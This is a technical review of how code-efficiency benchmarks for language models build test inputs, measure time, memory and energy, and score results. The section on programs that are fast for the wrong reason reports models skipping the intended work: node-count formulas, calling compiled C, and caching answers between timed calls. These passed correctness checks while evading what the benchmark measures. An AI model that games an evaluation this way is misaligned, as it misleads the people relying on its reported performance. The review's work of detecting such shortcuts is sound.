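The largest group of tasks, from EffiBench, provides little evidence about test inputs. According to Le and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the performant versions for these tasks. But Huang and colleagues had compared GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the 42 models they tested, with the canonical solutions, which are popular human-written programs. None of the correct programs from its three versions ran faster than the human solution, and on average they took more than three times as long. If the "performant" program is the slower one, a good test should find no improvement.

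Many of these programs may also be wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved only 42% to 49% of EffiBench's problems. Le and colleagues count a task as non-significant if the performant version fails a test that the canonical solution passes. If the programs they used fail as often as those in the original study, more than 500 of the 1,000 tasks would count as non-significant whatever the inputs.

The statistical test adds to the doubt because it checks only whether the performant version is faster. A performant version that is clearly slower gets the same label as one that is equally fast, so the paper overstates its result when it describes all 1,444 pairs as statistically indistinguishable. The paper also uses a one-sided test to compare average times across each benchmark and reports p-values that are often close to 1, which suggests that the performant versions are slower.

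Leaving out EffiBench barely changes the headline figure, since the other three benchmarks have 38 significant tasks out of 538, or 7.1%. The criticism therefore depends on whether the study treated those three fairly, which is uncertain for ENAMEL.

Le and colleagues count 164 ENAMEL tasks, but ENAMEL has only 142, and 164 is the size of HumanEval. The six-number limit is also hard to reconcile with levels of increasing size, though it would fit HumanEval's own tests, since the example in the problem description has six numbers. The 34 canonical solutions that exceeded ENAMEL's time limit took at least twice as long as the expert's solution does on its slowest input. Thirty runs should easily be enough to detect differences that large, yet the study found only 11 significant ones.

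The simplest explanation is that the team ran ENAMEL's expert solutions on HumanEval's original tests, or perhaps only on the small inputs of level 0. The study's timeout rule may also have contributed. If either program times out, here after 300 seconds, the task counts as non-significant, so a canonical solution too slow to finish in that time would count as evidence that the inputs are too easy. But this rule can't explain the six-number list. The paper does not say which of ENAMEL's test files the team used, and until someone checks the study's public replication package, the 6.7% is not good evidence about ENAMEL's scaled inputs.

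Le and colleagues describe the tests for one EvalPerf task, which counts how often each number occurs, as containing only small lists. Yet EvalPerf's selection rules allow only problems with large inputs on which programs clearly differ in how much computation they need. They also say that humans optimized EvalPerf's fast versions, although its reference solutions come from models. These discrepancies make the 13.6% figure hard to interpret, though they don't prove that the team ran the wrong files.

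The result for Mercury is easier to accept. Both programs come from past LeetCode submissions, and Mercury's problems are about as varied as EffiBench's. It seems that many of Mercury's "faster" solutions were never meaningfully faster, and that weak inputs hid the speed advantage of some of the others.

### Replacing the weak inputs

Le and colleagues then tried to write better inputs with three language-model agents. The first reads the problem and the code, then writes tests that should make inefficient code run longer. The system runs these tests on the canonical solution. If any fail, a second agent summarizes the cause from the error messages, and a third uses the summary to repair the tests. The agents produce ten tests per task in two batches of five, with up to three rounds of repair per batch and up to five more for the whole set. The system discards any test that still fails.

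The team applied this to 1,345 tasks that had shown no gain before, leaving out the 99 where the researchers had found no meaningful change. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the agents' model, the performant version was now significantly faster in 323 tasks (24.0%). With GPT-4o, it was faster in 342 (25.4%). Adding up the paper's figures for each benchmark shows large differences between them:

| Benchmark | Tasks retested | Now faster, DeepSeek-V3.1's tests | Now faster, GPT-4o's tests |
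|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 882 | 159 (18%) | 178 (20%) |
| ENAMEL | 138 | 86 (62%) | 82 (59%) |
| EvalPerf | 97 | 37 (38%) | 38 (39%) |
| Mercury | 228 | 41 (18%) | 44 (19%) |

ENAMEL's expert solutions benefit most. Counting the 11 tasks that were already significant, they are faster in 97 or 93 of the 164 tasks, depending on the model. Qiu and colleagues reported 95 problems on which a better algorithm or implementation makes a substantial difference. The two groups may not contain exactly the same problems, but the similar counts suggest that the expert solutions are as good as claimed and that the weakness was in the July study's inputs.

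The EffiBench figures partly support Le and colleagues. Up to 178 of the GPT-3.5 programs beat the human solution on larger inputs, so the original tests hid some differences. In the longest-stretch problem, the new tests replace ten-character strings with one that repeats `ab` 500,000 times. Both programs take linear time, but the canonical one drops characters from the start of the current stretch one at a time, while the other jumps straight to the right place. The large input reveals a difference in the constant factor that a ten-character string is too short to show.

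The first agent reads the code and looks for inputs that slow it down, and the system validates them on the canonical solution. A significant result therefore shows that the performant version is faster on these inputs, but not necessarily in general. Such a test is reasonable when the performant version's running time grows more slowly, because its advantage increases with input size. When two programs differ only in constant factors, each may be faster on different inputs, and a test designed around the weaknesses of one will favour the other.

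The agents also make mistakes. One canonical solution calls a helper function that does most of the computation, and the agent wrote its tests for that helper. The tests could not run on the faster version, which has no such function. About three quarters of the retested tasks still showed no gain, and it's unclear how many of these have no gain to detect and how many need a better input to reveal it.

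Le and colleagues also ran COFFE's generator on the same tasks. Its inputs revealed a significant gain in only 27 tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 6 with GPT-4o. That is surprisingly few for a method designed to produce stress inputs, even given the modest improvement that Peng and colleagues measured. Le and colleagues do not investigate why. Because they designed a competing method, it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the comparison.

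For future benchmarks, Le and colleagues suggest increasing the size of the inputs until a significant difference appears. This will nearly always work if the two programs' running times grow at different rates, but the required size may be far beyond anything a user would need. A benchmark could avoid this problem by reporting the size at which the difference appears. A developer whose lists never exceed 50 numbers could then ignore a difference that only becomes noticeable at 2,000.

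## Running the code and measuring time and memory

A program rarely takes exactly the same time twice on the same input, and it can record an excellent time without doing the intended work. PerfArena is a useful example of how a benchmark runs and measures programs because Rua and colleagues describe each step and tested most of them. Besides its 99 LeetCode problems, the benchmark uses ten compute-heavy tasks from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a public collection of programs for comparing languages.

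### From accepted program to running time

A program has to pass a correctness check before it is timed. Otherwise, a program that immediately returned a wrong answer would have the best time. PerfArena times only the programs that pass and counts the others as failures in pass@1.

The gate can also reject correct programs. Rua and colleagues check outputs for the ten Benchmarks Game tasks against those of C++ reference programs. They found 15 programs that an exact comparison had rejected even though their output differed from the reference only in formatting, letter case or line order. After reviewing rejections, they made 21 fixes to the comparison and to the way they extract code from the models' replies.

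The LeetCode problems have about 93 test cases each, too many to time for every program. The team recorded each case's instruction count, cache misses and other measures of processor load, then grouped similar cases. It kept one case from each group, plus the one that used the most energy, which usually left five per problem. As a check, the team timed Python and C++ programs for ten problems on all the cases. Using the smaller set changed which of two programs measured as faster in only 1.5% of comparisons.

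A single call on one of these cases may last a few microseconds, far less than it takes to start the Python interpreter. PerfArena therefore calls the function repeatedly on the same input for 1.5 seconds. The first 30% (0.45 seconds) is warm-up and doesn't count. During the warm-up, the processor's caches fill with the data the function needs, and in languages such as Java and JavaScript, a just-in-time compiler translates frequently used code into faster machine code. PerfArena then counts the calls completed in the remaining 1.05 seconds, so 420,000 calls would mean an average of 2.5 microseconds each.

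A function that sorts its input in place would receive an already sorted list from the second call onwards, so each call gets a fresh copy if the function changes its input. A compiler may also skip calls whose results are unused, so PerfArena combines the results into a checksum. In C++, PerfArena copies the input before every call and includes the copying in the measured time, which pulls time ratios towards 1, as any fixed overhead does.

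Rua and colleagues tested whether 0.45 seconds of warm-up is enough by repeating some measurements with three times the budget. The median change was at most 1.3% in every language except C#, where calls became faster by a median of 3.1% and by as much as 9.1%. Some C# programs had evidently not reached full speed, but the ranking of models in C# hardly changed.

Timing a warmed-up function makes sense for a service that handles similar requests all day, but less so for a script that runs once and exits. The Benchmarks Game tasks are closer to such a script. One untimed run first loads the files into the operating system's cache. Each timed run then starts a new process, and the measured time includes start-up. The inputs are sized so that the C++ programs take about a second.

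PerfArena's LeetCode cases are small, and repetition can't make up for that, so their timings may reflect constant factors more than growth rates.

### Separating a real difference from noise

Rua and colleagues repeat each time measurement seven times. For the median LeetCode program, the standard deviation of those readings is 1.3% of their average. The 95% confidence interval for the average is then

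±2.45 × 1.3% / √7 ≈ ±1.2%,

where 2.45 is the standard statistical factor for seven readings. A comparison of two programs contains noise from both, which widens the margin by a factor of √2, to 1.7%. PerfArena counts two programs as tied if their times differ by less than that. Programs that take 100 and 101 microseconds tie, while one that takes 100 beats one that takes 103. The Benchmarks Game programs vary more, by 2.8% at the median, so their margin is 3.7%.

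These margins are crude because half of the programs are noisier than the median program. This matters little in practice because the time rankings are almost the same without any margin.

For ENAMEL, Qiu and colleagues run each test six times and combine the readings with the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which they chose because outliers affect it little. The estimator averages every pair of readings, including each reading with itself, and takes the median of those averages. Suppose the six readings are 100, 101, 102, 103, 104 and 190 milliseconds, with the last one slow because another process interrupted the program. The mean is 116.7, higher than five of the six readings. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is 102.5, because only 6 of the 21 pairs include the slow reading.

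The median is also 102.5 in this example. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate usually varies less than the median when the noise is mild, because it makes better use of all the readings, but it tolerates fewer outliers. With six repeats, it protects against one bad reading but not two. If the fifth reading were also 190, 11 of the 21 pairs would include a slow reading and the estimate would rise to 145, while the median would stay at 102.5.

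If a LeetCode program crashes or times out on one of PerfArena's timing cases, Rua and colleagues leave out that case and give the others more weight. They never record a failed measurement as zero, because the crashed run would then seem to have taken no time. But if a program times out only on its heaviest input, its average is based on the easier ones, so it looks faster than it is.

### Clock time, instruction counts and online judges

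Wall-clock time, the real time that passes while a program runs, includes everything that makes a user wait, but it is also affected by whatever else the machine is doing. Peng and colleagues, who introduced COFFE, cite an earlier study in which two timings of the same program in the same environment differed by a factor of up to 1.91.

Instead of measuring running time, COFFE and EvalPerf count the processor instructions that a program executes. In Peng and colleagues' tests, repeated instruction counts for the same program varied by only 0.003% to 0.005%, compared with 2.37% to 5.65% for running times. Such a stable measure requires few repeated runs, and other programs running on the machine hardly affect it.

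Instructions don't all take the same time. A program that reads a large array in order and one that jumps around in it may execute nearly the same number of instructions, yet the second can be several times slower because the processor often has to wait for data from main memory. Splitting work between two cores can nearly halve the running time without reducing the instruction count. Instruction counts are therefore good for detecting an algorithm that does unnecessary work, but less reliable for comparing programs that use memory or multiple cores differently.

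Online judges, such as LeetCode's, time programs on their own servers. Rua and colleagues planned to base PerfArena's rankings on LeetCode's runtimes and submitted each program five times. Among the 1,268 programs that passed every time, the longest runtime was a median of 1.26 times the shortest, and 8.5 times in the worst case. A single measurement therefore can't reliably show which of two programs is faster when their runtimes differ by 20%. The team kept LeetCode's judge for checking correctness and built its own system for timing.

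The LeetCode histograms that the team used to choose its problems presumably contain the same noise, so some of the spread between fast and slow submissions may have nothing to do with the code.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses | Variation for one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time on a dedicated machine | The whole wait, including delays from memory | How the program would run on other hardware | Standard deviation of 1.3% to 2.8% (PerfArena medians) |
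| Instruction count | The amount of computation | Waiting for memory, gains from several cores | Standard deviation of 0.003% to 0.005% (COFFE) |
| Online judge | Time on the site's tests, compared with human submissions | Energy use, and control over the machine | Longest of five readings 26% above the shortest (median) |

### Results from a different machine

Rua and colleagues took all their measurements on one computer with a two-core Intel processor and 16 GB of memory. They ran one program at a time and didn't start a measurement while any core was more than 60% busy. They let the processor adjust its speed as it would in ordinary use, which makes the measurements more realistic but noisier.

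A faster computer would shorten every run time, but not necessarily by the same factor, because one program may benefit more from a larger cache and another from additional cores. Rua and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the relative efficiency of programs changed with the hardware, and they never mix different types of machine in one ranking. Someone who wants to add a model to the ranking but has a different type of computer therefore has to measure all the published programs again.

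Qiu and colleagues ran ENAMEL on virtual servers from Google Cloud, where other customers' work can affect speed. To compensate, they calibrated each program's time against the time the expert solution took on its slowest input. This corrects for anything that slows both programs equally, but not for a cache that can hold one program's data but not the other's.

Huang and colleagues tested EffiBench in several environments and report that the absolute values changed while the ranking of models was "rather stable". They support this with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which found no significant difference. But that test checks whether values tend to be higher in one group than in another, not whether the models keep the same order. If two computers produced the same set of scores with the order of the models reversed, the test would find no difference between them. A rank correlation between environments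 would be better evidence. The team also offers a public server that runs all programs in the same environment, which avoids the problem for anyone who uses it.

### Two ways to measure memory

Unlike peak memory, the memory integral also depends on how long a program holds its memory, so the two measures can rank programs differently. Suppose one program loads an entire file and finishes quickly, while another reads it in small pieces:

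| Program | Memory in use | Running time | Peak memory | Memory integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads the whole file | 400 MB | 1 second | 400 MB | 400 MB-seconds |
| Reads it in pieces | 100 MB | 10 seconds | 100 MB | 1,000 MB-seconds |

The program that reads the file in pieces has the lower peak memory use, and only it would run on a device with 200 MB free. The program that loads the whole file has the lower integral of memory use over time. The integral matters more on a shared server, where other programs can use the memory as soon as this one finishes.

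EffiBench reports both measures, but the integral partly duplicates the running time, since a program that takes twice as long with the same memory use has twice the integral. Huang and colleagues found that correct programs from StarCoder2-15B, an open model, took on average 2.59 times as long as the human solutions, with 1.71 times the peak memory and 4.83 times the memory integral. Multiplying the first two figures gives 4.43, close to the measured 4.83, so the integral seems to add little information here.

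Calculating the integral of memory use over time requires repeated readings during the run, which can slow the program down. PerfArena measures only peak memory, which the operating system already records for each process, and does so in a separate run to avoid affecting the timing. Rua and colleagues take one reading per program. In a trial with five readings, a single reading typically differed from the average by 1% or less, although some in Java and C# were further off. They treat programs as tied if their peak memory differs by less than a margin that depends on the language, from 0.7% in TypeScript to 9.8% in C#.

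Memory differences are especially hard to see with small inputs because the measured peak covers the whole process, including the language runtime (the software that runs the program, such as Python's interpreter). Suppose a runtime takes 40 MB and two programs need 1 MB and 3 MB for their own data. The second needs three times as much, but the measured peaks are 41 and 43 MB, a difference of about 5%. PerfArena would count that as a tie in Java, where the margin is 8.1%. Rua and colleagues suggest this as one reason peak memory didn't separate the models on the LeetCode problems. Larger inputs would help, and so might subtracting the memory used by a program that does nothing.

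### Why energy mostly follows time

PerfArena also reports energy, which Rua and colleagues read from counters built into the processor. Energy is power multiplied by time, and power varied little. For 90% of the LeetCode programs, the processor drew between 13.1 and 16.0 watts, a range whose top is about 22% above its bottom. Running times varied far more, and for a typical problem and language, the slowest correct program took 2.1 times as long as the fastest. Models therefore rank very similarly by energy and by time.

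Parallel programs are an exception because the processor draws more power when more cores are busy. A program that keeps both cores busy may finish in half the time but use more than half the energy. On the Benchmarks Game tasks, the fastest program drew more power than the others typically did in 49 of 70 combinations of task and language. Measuring energy separately from time would probably be more informative on machines with many cores, where power can vary more.

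### Programs that are fast for the wrong reason

An unusually fast program may use a better algorithm, or it may skip work the benchmark was meant to measure. PerfArena flags any accepted program that runs at least twice as fast as the median of the other models' programs for the same problem and language, and a person then reads the code. On the Benchmarks Game tasks, Rua and colleagues found five shortcuts this way.

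Four of the programs were solutions to binary-trees, a task that tests how quickly a program can allocate memory. A solution is meant to build many trees and compute a checksum, which is in effect a count of their nodes. A complete binary tree of depth d has 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes, so a tree of depth 18 has 524,287. The four programs calculated the count with a formula instead of building the trees, and ran 22 to 262 times faster than the fastest program that did build them.

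The fifth was a Python solution to n-body, a simulation of planets moving under gravity. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that compiled C code and called it from Python. It ran 64 times faster than the next fastest Python solution, but PerfArena was mostly timing C code.

Neither trick is necessarily bad programming. Someone who only wanted the number of nodes would prefer the formula, and many popular Python libraries rely on compiled C for speed. The results are misleading only because the benchmark is meant to compare memory allocation in one case and Python code in the other. Rua and colleagues left all five programs out of the efficiency rankings but still counted them as correct.

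The flag misses shortcuts that cut running time by less than half. It can also miss a shortcut that most models use, because the median is then fast too. This happened with programs that store their results. PerfArena calls a function thousands of times on the same input, and in Java, C# and Python it keeps the same object between calls, so a program can compute the answer once and then look it up. On one problem, a call took 31 nanoseconds in Java, compared with 2.5 microseconds in C++, where each call gets a new object.

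Rua and colleagues searched all 8,720 accepted LeetCode programs for data that persists between calls and read every match. They found 31 programs, across three problems, that store results. The flag had caught only 13 of them. They then retimed the 30 written in Java, C# and Python, creating a new object for each call. These became 30 times slower at the median, while other programs for the same problems slowed by only 1%. The rankings barely changed because only three problems were affected. Creating a new object doesn't always clear stored results, since a program can keep them in static variables, which all its objects share.

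Another error appeared only at full input size. For the Benchmarks Game tasks, PerfArena checks correctness on small inputs. In the timed runs on large inputs, it checks only that the program exits normally. In n-body, a program prints the total energy of the planets at the start and end of the simulation, and the correctness check allows an error of up to 0.000001. Two programs by Grok 4.6 had a slightly wrong starting position for Jupiter. This changed the initial energy by 0.00000007, so they passed. After 15 million steps at full size, the error had grown to 0.0000014, over the limit.

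The team found the two programs by running all 735 accepted solutions at full size and comparing their outputs with those of the C++ references. The other 733 matched. A wrong starting position probably doesn't make a simulation faster, but a different error could end a large run early and make the program look very fast. Checking the output of the timed run would catch such a program.

It would not catch the tree formula, though, because the formula's output is correct at every size. If a program skipped the intended work, returned the right answer and ran only 1.8 times as fast as the median, neither the flag nor the full-size comparison would detect it, so someone would have to read the code.

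## Turning the measurements into a score

At this stage a benchmark has a running time for every correct program and none for the problems a model failed. To rank the models, its designers have to turn each time into a score and decide how much to penalize a failure. These decisions can matter as much as the measurements, because either of two models can rank first on the same times, depending on the scoring.

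In the formulas below, t is the generated program's running time on a problem and r is the reference solution's.

### Comparing a program with one reference

EffiBench averages the time ratio t / r over the problems a model solved. A result of 3 means the model's correct programs take three times as long as the reference solutions on average. EffiBench normalises peak memory and the memory integral in the same way. The scale is easy to read, but it has no upper limit, so a single very slow program can inflate the average. The average also leaves out every problem the model failed.

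EffiBench-X turns the ratio upside down and caps it. A correct program scores

s = min(r / t, 1)

and a failed one scores 0. The average over all problems, as a percentage, is the model's result. A program that takes twice as long as the human reference scores 50%, and one that takes half as long scores 100%, the same as a program that only equals it. Qing and colleagues calculate percentages for peak memory and the memory integral with the same formula.

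The weakness of this score is that it mixes slow code with wrong code. Dividing the percentage by pass@1 separates the two. Failures add nothing to the total, so the result is the average score of the correct programs.

| Model | Time score | pass@1 | Average score of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.2% | 70.4% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8% | 79.4% | 60% |

Qing and colleagues report that even the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, reaches only about 62% of human efficiency. But about 30 of the 38 missing points come from problems it failed, and only 8 from slow code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short mostly because its code is slow, which loses it about 32 points, compared with 21 for failures. The peak-memory percentages are even less informative about efficiency, because for all 26 models they are within four points of pass@1 and so mostly reflect correctness.

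COFFE's efficient@k goes back to a pass/fail result. Peng and colleagues take the formula for pass@k and change what counts as a success:

efficient@k = 1 − C(n − c_f, k) / C(n, k)

Here c_f is the number of the n sampled programs that are correct and faster, measured by instruction count, than the best reference solution. The result estimates the chance that at least one of k programs meets both conditions, so it can never exceed pass@k.

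This method is simple and outliers can't easily distort it, but it doesn't reflect how far a program's instruction count is from the reference's. If the reference executes 100 million instructions, a program that executes 99 million gets full credit, while programs that execute 101 million and 10 billion both get none. If a model reproduced the best reference solution exactly, tiny fluctuations in the count would decide its result.

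### Placing a program within a range

Mercury's score, which Du and colleagues call Beyond, uses the slowest and fastest of the collected LeetCode submissions as the ends of a scale:

Beyond = (t_slowest − t) / (t_slowest − t_fastest)

A program outside the range gets the score at the nearer end of the range, and a failed program gets 0. The model's score is again an average over problems.

Suppose the submissions take between 20 and 120 milliseconds. A program that takes 60 milliseconds scores (120 − 60) / (120 − 20) = 0.6. It would get the same score even if most of the submissions took 30 milliseconds, so the score isn't the share of submissions it beats. Adding one submission that takes 1,020 milliseconds would raise the program's score to 0.96.

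EvalPerf's differential performance score does count programs. It is the share of the model-written samples that belong to groups whose reference solutions the new program matches or beats. If there are m groups, ordered from slowest to fastest, with sizes n₁ to n_m, and the program gets as far as group j, then

DPS = (n₁ + … + n_j) / (n₁ + … + n_m).

With groups of 50, 30, 15 and 5 samples, a program that reaches the third group scores 95%. A normalised version counts groups instead of samples, so the same program scores 3/4, or 75%. The choice matters when most models write the same mediocre solution, because the first version then gives a high score to any program that does better than that solution.

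Neither version shows how large the differences are. The third and fourth groups may differ by a factor of two or a hundred. The score also depends on which models supplied the samples. A program that was better than 95% of the samples in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026.

### How ENAMEL scores one program

Qiu and colleagues wanted ENAMEL to have a graded score that could handle censored running times. Suppose the reference takes 1 second and the harness stops a program after 5 seconds. The program's true r / t could be anything up to 0.2, and for an infinite loop it is 0. A benchmark that records the time as 5 seconds gives the program 0.2, the highest possible value. Qiu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for overestimating efficiency in this way.

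They solve the problem with a score that falls to zero exactly at the time limit T. After that point the true time makes no difference, so nobody needs to know it. For a correct program, the score on one level of inputs is

f = max(T − t, 0) / (T − r),

where t and r are the slowest times of the program and the reference on that level's inputs. A program that is as fast as the reference scores 1, and the score then falls in a straight line. Mercury's formula has the same shape, with the slowest submission in place of the time limit.

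ENAMEL then combines the three timed levels with weights of 3, 3 and 4:

e = (3f₁ + 3f₂ + 4f₃) / 10

If the program is wrong, e is 0. Here is an example with invented times, where the limit is 2 seconds, twice the reference's slowest time:

| Level | Reference | Program | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 1.8 / 1.9 = 0.95 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.3 s | 0.8 s | 1.2 / 1.7 = 0.71 | 3 |
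| 3 | 1.0 s | stopped at 2 s | 0 | 4 |

The program's score is (3 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.71 + 0) / 10, or about 0.50.

When the program takes twice as long as the reference, it loses only 5% of the credit on level 1 but all of it on level 3. The formula depends on how much of the time limit a program wastes, so a given time ratio matters more on large inputs. That is reasonable if a user cares about seconds rather than ratios, but it makes the score depend on where the designers set the limit. The weights are also a judgement, and someone who works mostly with small inputs might prefer different ones.

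A program can score above 1 on a level, but not above T / (T − r), the score it would get if it took no time. That limit is at most 2 because r is never more than half of T.

### From one program to k samples

A model's result should also reflect that a user can ask for several programs and keep the best. Pass@k does this for correctness, but its formula counts successes and failures, so it can't use a fractional score such as 0.5. Qiu and colleagues express pass@k in a different form that allows such scores.

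Let g be 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. Among k programs, the largest g is 1 if at least one program is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected value of that maximum, meaning its average over many repeated draws, is therefore the probability that at least one program is correct:

pass@k = P(at least one of k programs is correct) = E[max(g₁, …, g_k)]

The right-hand side still makes sense if the values lie between 0 and 1. Replacing g with the efficiency score e gives

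eff@k = E[max(e₁, …, e_k)],

the expected best score among k programs.

As with pass@k, drawing only k programs would give a noisy estimate, so ENAMEL uses a larger sample of n programs and averages over every possible group of k. There is no need to list the groups. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest, and call the r-th lowest e₍ᵣ₎ (here r is a position in the list, not a time). This score is the best in a group if the group contains it and takes its other k − 1 members from the r − 1 scores below it. That happens in C(r − 1, k − 1) of the C(n, k) groups, so the estimate is

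eff@k ≈ Σ [C(r − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] · e₍ᵣ₎, summed from r = k to n.

Suppose a model writes four programs for a problem, with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and k is 2. There are six possible pairs:

| Best score in the pair | Pairs | Share of pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.033 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2/6 | 0.200 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 3/6 | 0.500 |

The contributions add up to an estimated eff@2 of 0.733. The score of 0 isn't in the sum because it is never the higher score in a pair. With k = 1 the formula gives the average score, 0.45, and with k = 4 it gives the best score, 1.0. If the program that scored 0 is wrong and the other three are correct, pass@2 is 1, since every pair contains a correct program. eff@2 is lower because two attempts often won't produce the fastest solution.

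If every score is 0 or 1, the estimate reduces to the usual formula for pass@k. It is unbiased because each group of k independent samples has the same distribution as a fresh draw of k, so averaging over groups leaves the expected value unchanged. Qiu and colleagues prove that its variance is at most k/n times that of drawing only k programs. With 100 samples, the variance of eff@10 is at most a tenth of what 10 samples would give. The same 100 samples don't reduce the variance of eff@100, because they form only one group of 100. The team drew 200 samples per problem from smaller models but 100 from larger ones, so the larger models' eff@100 is the best score among the samples for each problem, averaged over the problems.

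For large n the numbers of groups become enormous, so ENAMEL's code calculates each share from the previous one, starting with the highest score. That score has a share of k/n, and the share at position r is the share at r + 1 multiplied by 1 − (k − 1)/r. In the example this gives 1/2, then 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, then 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, as in the table.

A high eff@100 is useful only to someone who can generate 100 programs, test them all and time the correct ones on realistic inputs. The relevant figure for a developer who accepts the first program is eff@1.

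### PerfArena's duels

PerfArena compares models in duels. Rua and colleagues call one problem in one language a cell. When two models both solve a cell, the one with the faster program wins the duel, and a tie gives each half a win.

They then fit a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. It gives each language model a strength, here called q, and assumes that the chance of model i beating model j is

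P(i beats j) = q_i / (q_i + q_j).

The fitting procedure searches for strengths that make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If there were only two models and one won 60 times out of 100, their strengths would be in the ratio 3 to 2.

The published figure is a model's average chance of winning against each of the others. Suppose three models have strengths 3, 2 and 1. The first beats the second with probability 3/5 and the third with probability 3/4, so its win probability is 67.5%. The other two get 53.3% and 29.2%. The scores always average 50% across the models, so they are relative and would not change if every model's code became twice as fast.

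Unlike counting wins, the method allows for the strength of each model's opponents. This matters because two models duel only in cells that both solve, so some pairs have more duels than others. But the method also assumes that one model has the same chance of beating another in every cell, whatever the type of problem. That is unlikely if one is good at string processing and the other at numerical work.

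The margin also doesn't affect the result of a duel, so on the LeetCode problems, being 2% faster counts as the same win as being ten times faster. Rua and colleagues therefore also publish time ratios, dividing each program's time by that of the fastest program any model wrote for the cell.

### Failed problems can reverse a ranking

How a benchmark scores failures can determine which model ranks first. In this invented example, the reference solution takes 1 second on each of three problems, and the time limit is 5 seconds.

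| Problem | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| 2 | 1 s | 2 s | failed |
| 3 | 1 s | 4 s | failed |

Model A does everything that model B does and solves two more problems, though slowly. The scoring methods disagree about which is better:

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time ratio over solved problems, as in EffiBench (lower is better) | 2.33 | 1.00 | B |
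| ENAMEL-style score, zero for failure | 0.67 | 0.33 | A |
| Capped r / t, zero for failure, as in EffiBench-X | 0.58 | 0.33 | A |
| Mean time ratio over problems that both solved | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| Share of programs faster than the reference, as in COFFE | 0 | 0 | Tie |

In the first row, A's average is (1 + 2 + 4) / 3, while B's is based on a single problem. In the second row, A's programs score (5 − 1)/4 = 1, (5 − 2)/4 = 0.75 and (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25, for an average of 0.67. B gets one full score and two zeros.

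The ENAMEL-style result depends on the generous time limit. ENAMEL itself sets the limit at twice the reference's time, which is 2 seconds here. With that limit, A's second and third programs would score 0 and the models would tie at 0.33, even though A solved every problem and B solved only one.

The first row is the hardest to defend because failing improves B's score. If model A had returned wrong answers on problems 2 and 3, its score would have improved from 2.33 to 1.00.

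EffiBench's results show this effect. Huang and colleagues explain that open models with a lower pass@1 tend to look more efficient because they solve only relatively simple problems, where efficient code is easier to write. They nevertheless name StarCoder2-15B as the open model with the most efficient code, which takes on average 2.59 times as long to run as the reference solution. Its pass@1 was 0.7%, so this average covers about seven of the 1,000 problems. GPT-4's average of 3.12 covers about 508 problems, so the two figures are hardly comparable.

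To check for this problem, the team recalculated the results for seven commercial models on the 210 problems that all of them solved. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo moved from last place, with a ratio of 3.40, to third, with 3.07. Part of the change came from one program that took almost 69 times as long as the reference on a problem outside the shared set. Without that program, the original average would be about 3.27.

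Comparing models only on problems they all solved is fair in that it uses the same tasks for each model, but here it discarded 79% of the benchmark, presumably including most of the difficult problems. Adding a weak model shrinks the shared set further. Including StarCoder2-15B would leave at most about seven problems, and the open models had so few solved problems in common that the team didn't attempt this comparison for them.

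PerfArena's duels reduce the loss, since only the two models being compared must have solved a cell. Its average time ratios, however, cover all the cells that a model solved, and they have the same bias as EffiBench's. On the LeetCode problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has the second-best ratio of the 13 models, 1.90, behind GPT-6 Astra's 1.73. It also has the lowest pass@1 on these problems, 88.5%, and fails mostly on the hard ones. Dividing the two ratios suggests that its code takes 10% longer than GPT-6 Astra's, but on the cells that both models solved, it takes 23% longer.

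These are geometric means, so the two figures would match, except for rounding, if both models had solved the same cells. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7% of the cells, so nearly all of the difference must come from those that GPT-5.4 mini failed. Leaving those out makes GPT-5.4 mini look considerably faster than it is.

The bias can also make a model look slower than it is. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash solved only 22 of the 70 cells based on the Benchmarks Game. By the published averages, its code takes 41% longer than GPT-6 Astra's, but on shared cells the figure is at most 29%. Knowing that a model failed many problems is therefore not enough to correct its average.

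Scoring a failure as zero avoids this selection and removes the reward for failing. But it sets a fixed penalty for a wrong program, regardless of how much harm that program would do. A developer with good tests can discard a wrong program and ask for another, but without such tests, a wrong program may do far more harm than a slow one. It is probably safest to report the zero-for-failure score together with pass@1 and a comparison on shared problems. If the same model does best on all three, that result doesn't depend on how failures are treated.

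### Averages and caps

Suppose a program is ten times slower than the reference on one problem and ten times faster on another. Its time ratios are 10 and 0.1, and their arithmetic mean is 5.05, so the program seems about five times slower on average. Its speed-ups, r / t, are 0.1 and 10, which have the same arithmetic mean, so it also seems about five times faster. The geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the n values, is 1 in both cases.

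Arithmetic means of ratios are also sensitive to outliers. On EffiBench's 210 shared problems, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average time ratio of 3.10, slightly worse than the June version's 3.05. One of the March version's programs took 16.24 times as long as the reference. Without that program, the March average falls to about 3.04, slightly better than the June version's. Changing one of 210 ratios from 3 to 16.24 would raise a geometric mean by only 0.8%.

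COFFE's average speed-ups need similar caution. Peng and colleagues report an average of 8.28 for GPT-4o's single functions, but only 57% of its correct programs beat the reference (an efficient@1 of 44.6% divided by a pass@1 of 77.6%). Some very large speed-ups must account for the average, so it does not show that GPT-4o's code is usually much faster than the reference.

PerfArena averages its ratios with the geometric mean, which is the better choice for comparing two models. However, a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so it can't include failures the way ENAMEL and EffiBench-X do. It also gives every problem equal weight. Halving a running time of one millisecond counts as much as halving one of an hour, though only the hour matters to someone who has to run both programs. If the actual workload is known, total running time is more useful than any average of ratios.

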